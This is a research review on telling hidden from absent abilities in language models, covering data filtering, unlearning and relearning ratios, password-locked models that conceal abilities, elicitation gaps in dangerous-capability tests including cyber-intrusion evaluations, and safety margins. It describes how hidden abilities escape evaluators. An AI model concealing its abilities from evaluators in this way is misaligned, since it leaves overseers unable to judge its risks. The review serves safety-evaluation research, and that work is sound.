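Researchers can build a model that lacks an ability by removing the relevant text before pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with a public set of proxy questions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed about 8–9% of documents, those containing several terms from a list, and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

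Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. To show that the knowledge was missing, the researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version.

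O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This amount of text is under 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to pre-train the models, and O'Brien and colleagues say it isn't very large.

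Filtering removed facts but not the ability to use them, since the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

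### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. A model can score badly after unlearning because the knowledge is gone or because it has become harder to reach. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they report that the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts.

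The test facts weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have kept them. This hidden-fact design is the reverse of the news experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which the facts were certainly new and the training supplied them. The hidden-fact design works less well for skills, because practice on some multiplication problems can teach a model to solve others.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned facts even when the training data contains none of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on questions phrased like the forgotten ones, but about other people or things, brought the forgotten answers back, while training on questions about the same people or things in a different format did not. Unlearning in these cases seems to have suppressed a way of answering more than the facts themselves. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*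 (2026) reports a similar effect inside networks whose concepts are logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken.

A model that recovers knowledge after fine-tuning may have relearned it rather than retained it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can teach the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, even if the data look unrelated. To interpret a recovery, one needs to know how fast a model that never had the knowledge would learn it from the same data.

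### Comparing the cost of restoring and teaching

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison between models that behaved almost identically. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried.

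The bilingual model had also seen twice as much text, which might have made it a better learner overall. A second experiment reduces that worry by training two models for the same number of steps. One trained on all four arithmetic operations, and the other on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. Again, the model that had originally learned multiplication and division picked them up faster, even though its outputs had matched the other model's before relearning.

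A freshly initialised model that copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the speed of the English-only model, so the advantage was in the old weights and didn't transfer through the outputs. No test of first answers could reliably have told such models apart, no matter how large the k in pass@k. Donoway and colleagues use excess description length to make the same point about latent and absent abilities.

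The comparison can be written as a ratio,

r = T / T₀,

where T is the amount of training a model needs to reach a chosen score, and T₀ is the amount needed by a similar model that never had the ability. A ratio near 1 suggests that the ability was absent, and a ratio well below 1 suggests that much of it was still there.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used several methods to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything.

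| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed | r, relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens | 0.15 |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million | 1 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment | 92 million | 1.08 |
| Confining biology to a few parameters during training, then deleting them | 92 million | 1.08 |

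The last row is a useful check on the test. That model trained on biology articles, but after the researchers deleted the parameters that stored the knowledge, relearning it took as much training as learning it from scratch.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same rule to knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. It gives the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a model retrained without the facts, and counts only the unlearned model's advantage over the retrained model as a leak.

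### When the ratio misleads

The gap was much smaller in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to learn medicine as an unlearned model needed to recover it. A model trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much. Documents on other subjects often mention medicine, so removing whole documents leaves some medical content in the training data. Rathi and Radford estimate that removing documents slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold, and removing words and phrases more than 7,000-fold. If the comparison model isn't really ignorant, T₀ will be too low and a hidden ability will look absent.

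The unlearned model also started with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, but it recovered first. Ranking the models by their initial scores would have put it last, even though it had retained the most knowledge.

The way recovery is measured may matter as much as the filter. Both this study and a later one by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), *DETER*, fine-tuned filtered models on medical research articles until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. In the later study, a filtered model with about a billion parameters reached that point after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach it much medicine, so it may mostly have learned how research articles are written, which the unfiltered model had no chance to learn from the educational web pages it was trained on. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both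 stages, so learning the style would have helped their models less, which may be why they found a larger gap. Questions with right answers, which O'Brien and colleagues used, would be a better measure.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model can be made harder to teach than one that only lacks the knowledge. During pre-training on filtered data, they regularly inserted a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying unlearning to the filtered model after pre-training raised the number of tokens needed only about 1.5 times. A model may therefore need many tokens because its training made it harder to teach, as well as because it lacks the knowledge. If the same treatment slowed the recovery of an ability the model did have, the ratio could be near 1 and the ability would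 appear to be absent.

A low ratio shows only that the model kept something useful, which could be the whole ability or a related one. For example, a model that knows Japanese but not Korean would probably learn Korean faster than one that knows only English.

### Complete abilities and partial ones

The planted abilities also cover a selected set of tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only the programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, and they trained the strong model on each task before hiding its ability. The locked models therefore had a well-practised ability that a simple rule switched off. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden abilities may be less prominent in the model and may depend on context in more complicated ways. They also note that a model with a naturally hidden ability might never produce a good answer by chance, so reinforcement learning would have no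 good answers to reward.

A password also makes it easier to measure how much of a hidden ability a method recovers. Suppose fine-tuning raises a locked model's score on a task from 10% to 40%. If the model scores 42% with its password, fine-tuning has recovered nearly all of the hidden ability, and if it scores 90%, fine-tuning has missed most of it. An ordinary model has no password, so nobody knows what it would score with full recovery. A method that recovers 95% of deliberately hidden abilities might recover far less of an ability that a model has only in part, and some of the apparent recovery might be new learning.

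The filtered models are the opposite extreme, since their makers removed as much of a subject as they could. Most abilities that matter for the debate about post-training probably lie between these extremes. A base model has usually seen some relevant examples and can do some of the steps some of the time. A test that separates fully hidden abilities from fully absent ones may not give a clear answer for these partial abilities.

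Researchers could build models for the cases in between, where an ability is only partly learned. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of models on English stories with increasing amounts of Spanish added, and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. They used the results to measure how much Spanish leaked past their method. Researchers could also use the series to calibrate the relearning test. Fine-tuning each model on Spanish would show how much less fine-tuning a model needs to reach a given score when it has already seen more Spanish. Similarly, researchers could calibrate methods that search for hidden abilities by locking models that are only partly competent.

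## Elicitation gaps in dangerous-capability evaluations

Companies that develop large models have no password they can use to check their judgments of such partial abilities. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks. If the model scores well below a set threshold, the company can argue that the model lacks the ability and so needs no special protections. That argument fails if the test missed an ability that someone else can bring out later.

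### The most that a bad actor could get

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view that evaluators should find the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing time as "a motivated bad actor" would put in.

Shah and colleagues give several reasons for trying to raise a model's score in dangerous-capability evaluations. Anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so evaluators should test it without them. Someone may also discover a better prompting method or tool after the release, when it is too late to add protections. A serious attempt to raise the score can also reveal that a model has an ability even though it did badly on the test.

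*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that dangerous-capability evaluations work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but attackers may invest heavily once a model offers them something new. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability.

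Google DeepMind's definition covers instilling new capabilities as well as unlocking existing ones. If an attacker had the resources to teach the model a new skill, a complete evaluation would need to include that training. Better prompts and tools take the fewest resources to try, but they mostly unlock what the model can already do, so an evaluation limited to them would capture only part of the gap.

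### How large the measured gaps are

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may mean more than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

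C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues estimated this ratio from other researchers' results for enhancements such as web browsing and prompts with worked examples. Most of the ratios were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which far more people can afford.

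The gain from a single enhancement varied enormously between tests. InstructGPT's post-training was equivalent to increasing compute more than 3,900-fold on instruction following and more than 130-fold on some other language tests, but it gave no gain on many others. The method also works poorly on tasks that every unenhanced model fails. If no unenhanced model has matched the enhanced score, the compute one would need to match it (C′) is unknown, and the largest model tested gives only a lower bound.

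A 2024 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the effect of elicitation with the effect of changing the model, and the results were mixed. On 195 tasks for AI agents, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best agent. METR's own work on prompts, tools and choosing between possible actions then raised GPT-4's score only from 30% to 38%, which could be chance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than the model version.

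The experimenters spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so poor prompting may partly explain its low score. The experiment also couldn't show how much of the rise to 30% came from unlocking and how much from instilling, because OpenAI's post-training may have done both.

More recent tests have found larger gaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two setups. The standard setup carries forward notes that the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's score and the cost of the test at four levels of reasoning effort.

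| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The gap between the setups was 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum effort, so the elicitation gap can vary with effort even for one model on one test. The better setup was also cheaper, so a large budget does not guarantee good elicitation.

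In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it scored 100% with the adapted one. The newer model's best score was 7.6 points higher than the older model's on the standard setup and 0.1 points higher on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve. Switching from the standard setup to the adapted one added about 30 points for the newer model and 37 for the older one.

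A standard setup is useful for ranking models because it treats them all alike, but for a safety test, the score on the best available setup matters more. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, but security tests can also show large gaps between setups. Shah and colleagues cite work that improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. If the measure is a success rate, it can rise twentyfold only from 5% or less, which means the model rarely solved those tasks at first.

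### What published evaluations leave out

A reader can't judge the elicitation gap in a published result without knowing how the researchers ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far tested models lagged behind the best public model of the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. This gap is between different models, not an elicitation gap in one model. It also depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model in the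 index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Small weaknesses in elicitation could compound. If each of nine settings preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, the model would show only 39% of its full performance. Gringras and Salahshoor also work through an example in which the losses leave 12%, but several steps change the model as well as the setting. They note that the settings can interact and compensate for one another, so 12% is only an illustration.

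### From half-solved tasks to a score of zero

METR chose tasks that it thought were suitably difficult for the agents of the time. For some groups of tasks, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the group only if the agent succeeded at least once. METR acknowledged that this may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The measured gaps of 25 and 8 points also describe tasks that models could already partly solve, whereas a company worried about a dangerous ability often has a model that scores zero.

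Suppose better elicitation multiplies a model's odds of success by about eight, as in the rise from 5% to 30%. The table shows the effect on three tasks that the model attempts ten times each.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring zero in ten attempts | Success rate after better elicitation | Chance of at least one success in ten further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.8% | 8% |
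| 0.0001% | over 99.9% | 0.0008% | 0.008% |

The model may well score zero on all three tasks at first. Better elicitation would make the first task easy for an attacker who can try several times, but the third would still be too hard. Adding 25 points to each score would badly overestimate the risk on the second and third tasks.

The odds may also rise by much more than a factor of eight. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compressed its long conversations, the model solved all six levels. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra pointed in the same direction. These settings don't change the model's weights, so it must already have been able to solve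 the later levels. An estimate based on partly solved games could have missed this, because the official setup seems to have held the model back much more in this game than in others.

A test of hacking ability showed an even sharper rise from zero, though between different models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

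The institute switched off the cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for testing what the models can do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show how often the model would succeed against a defended company.

Comparing Sol with Astra also doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because they are different models. Sol might have succeeded with better tools or some fine-tuning, or it might have been far from success. Even twelve failures in twelve attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 22%. To measure the gap, the institute would have to test Sol again on the same network with better elicitation.

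Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown security flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol started with almost the same score on each of the first three levels, but its gains ranged from 15 to 49 points. The odds of success rose about tenfold on the easy challenges and less than threefold on the medium ones. The gain at one level would have poorly predicted the gain at another, even when the starting scores were similar.

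Sol scored zero on both Zero Energy and the elite challenges. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, completed Zero Energy every time but solved none of the elite challenges. An evaluator could not have predicted from Sol's scores which test Astra would pass.

### What an attacker has to supply

If a dangerous ability is already in the model, an attacker may need only a better prompt or tool to unlock it, and neither requires a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless examples might also work, since fine-tuning the password-locked models on one field of mathematics restored hidden abilities in others.

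An attacker who wants to teach a model missing knowledge needs a source for it. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained models without text on biological threats, and these models withstood later training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Someone who can collect that much relevant text, and tell good material from bad, may already know much of what the model would learn. The model could still help that person work faster, but it would be less help to a beginner.

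This distinction is weaker for skills that a program can check. For example, a program can tell whether a model has broken into a practice network, so an attacker could use reinforcement learning to teach the model things the attacker doesn't know. The attacker would need computing time, suitable practice tasks and a model that at least occasionally succeeds or earns partial reward. Laboratory procedures are harder to check. Evaluators who measure the elicitation gap by fine-tuning on a few examples may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve, and by more in hacking than in biology.

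Shah and colleagues propose that an ability has been completely removed when restoring it takes about as much training as creating it in a model that never had it. In the notation of the relearning tests, r = T/T₀ should be close to 1.

For safety, the cost of restoring a dangerous skill matters as well as the ratio of that cost to the cost of teaching the skill from scratch. If a skill takes $5,000 to teach from scratch, an attacker can restore it for $5,000 even after complete removal. If it takes $5 million to teach, restoring it in a model that retains much of it, with a ratio of 0.1, still costs $500,000. Evidence that a skill is absent is therefore reassuring only if the skill is expensive to teach.

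Evaluators may find an ability by fine-tuning a model that the public can use only through a company's website. The company can then argue that ordinary users can't reach the ability, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that this argument depends on preventing theft of the weights. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the fine-tuning.

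### Safety margins

A company can allow for an elicitation gap by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a score of S marks that level, and outsiders might add g points through better elicitation, the company should have protections ready when its own test reaches

S − g.

If S = 50% and g = 10 points, for example, protections should be ready when a model scores 40%. But g is usually measured on tasks the model partly solves. A margin in percentage points gives no warning on a test like Zero Energy, where one model failed every time and a later one always succeeded.

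Shah and colleagues describe safety margins measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. These margins give a developer time to prepare before a future model crosses the threshold. A margin in months protects less if progress speeds up, because models improve more between tests.

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer for a different problem, the enhancement of an existing model. If a developer retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and expects outsiders to add the equivalent of another fivefold increase, the buffer would need to cover a 20-fold increase, assuming the two gains multiply. They may not, because some enhancements work better on larger models.

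In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. They also point out that better tools or new attack methods may call for stronger protections even if the model has not changed.

The policies scored between 8% and 34% overall on 65 criteria from established risk management, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, so nobody can calculate a margin below those thresholds. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

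OpenAI has handled uncertainty differently. Before Astra's release, it wrote that, given the model's strong preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its safety policy. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

If a company must take precautions whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a score of zero isn't enough by itself. Evaluators also have to show that they tried hard enough to elicit the capability. But the *Singapore Consensus* holds that current tests can't rule out any given dangerous capability. If that is right, a strict version of the rule would require precautions for almost every model, so companies also have to say how much evidence would be enough to rule a capability out.

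### Scoring partial progress

Shah and colleagues recommend tests that record gradual improvement, for example by setting milestones within a long task. The AI Security Institute did this with The Last Ones, an easier simulated network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it but averaged 16 steps. Counting only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that couldn't take the first step.

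The average number of steps a model completes doesn't show how close it is to success. If a model has the same chance of completing each step of a 32-step task and stops at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies about a 95% chance per step and a 22% chance of completing the task. Such a model would fail all of its first ten attempts, as Opus 4.6 did, about 9% of the time. A model that always completes the first 16 steps and always gets stuck on the next would have the same average but no chance of finishing.

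The first model would complete the attack about half the time if its chance of success at each step rose to 98%. The second would need to learn whatever the next step requires. To tell the two models apart, evaluators need to know where each attempt ended.

They could also start some attempts at a later step. If a model always fails at one step but can do everything after it, an attacker who can do that step by hand could leave the rest to the model. The accidental head start in Zero Energy was informative for this reason, although it makes the result harder to compare with an attack from the beginning.

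### Testing the base model

Testing the base model may reveal an ability that safety tuning has hidden. The base model has no trained refusals, and in some of the mathematics comparisons it solved problems that its post-trained version no longer solved. A company that publishes a base model's weights should test that model in any case, because attackers will have it.

A base model's failure on a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. It may fail because it stops partway through a long task or doesn't use tools in the required format. GPT-4 scored 5% as a base model and 30% after post-training, so testing only the base model could have missed much of what it could do. Fine-tuning a model to be helpful and follow instructions, without training it to refuse anything, is usually a better way to find the most it can do.

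The base model is more useful for finding out where the ability came from. Evaluators could have it attempt each part of a task separately, as in the test suggested earlier for long proofs, with enough example exchanges in the prompt to demonstrate what to do. A company could use the result to judge how easily someone else might unlock the same ability.

### When to stop trying

Every method of elicitation faces the objection that it has no natural stopping point. Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and they leave open how much effort is appropriate. They consider it too conservative and a poor use of resources for evaluators to put in more effort than any likely attacker would.

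Evaluators who stop when more effort no longer raises the score much can underestimate what a model can do. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 16.2 points from medium to high effort, by 4.5 at the next level and by 3.4 at the last. An evaluator who looked only at reasoning effort might have guessed that the model's limit was around 65%. With the other setup, it scored above 98% at all four levels.

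Evaluators need to try several elicitation methods, such as better tools, fine-tuning and more attempts, before they treat a flat performance curve as the limit of a model's ability. They can develop these methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another, so that they don't mistake tuning to particular questions for a general gain. The first set should include some tasks that the model always fails at first, because methods that work well on tasks it sometimes solves may do nothing for those.

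Elicitation has no natural end, but an evaluator can choose a reasonable stopping point by naming an attacker, estimating that attacker's money, skill and access, and trying each promising method with at least those resources. The evaluator could then make a claim about that attacker, for example that a small group with $100,000 and no copy of the weights probably couldn't use the model to break into a certain kind of network. They would need to recheck the claim whenever fine-tuning became cheaper or someone published a better tool, even if the model stayed the same.
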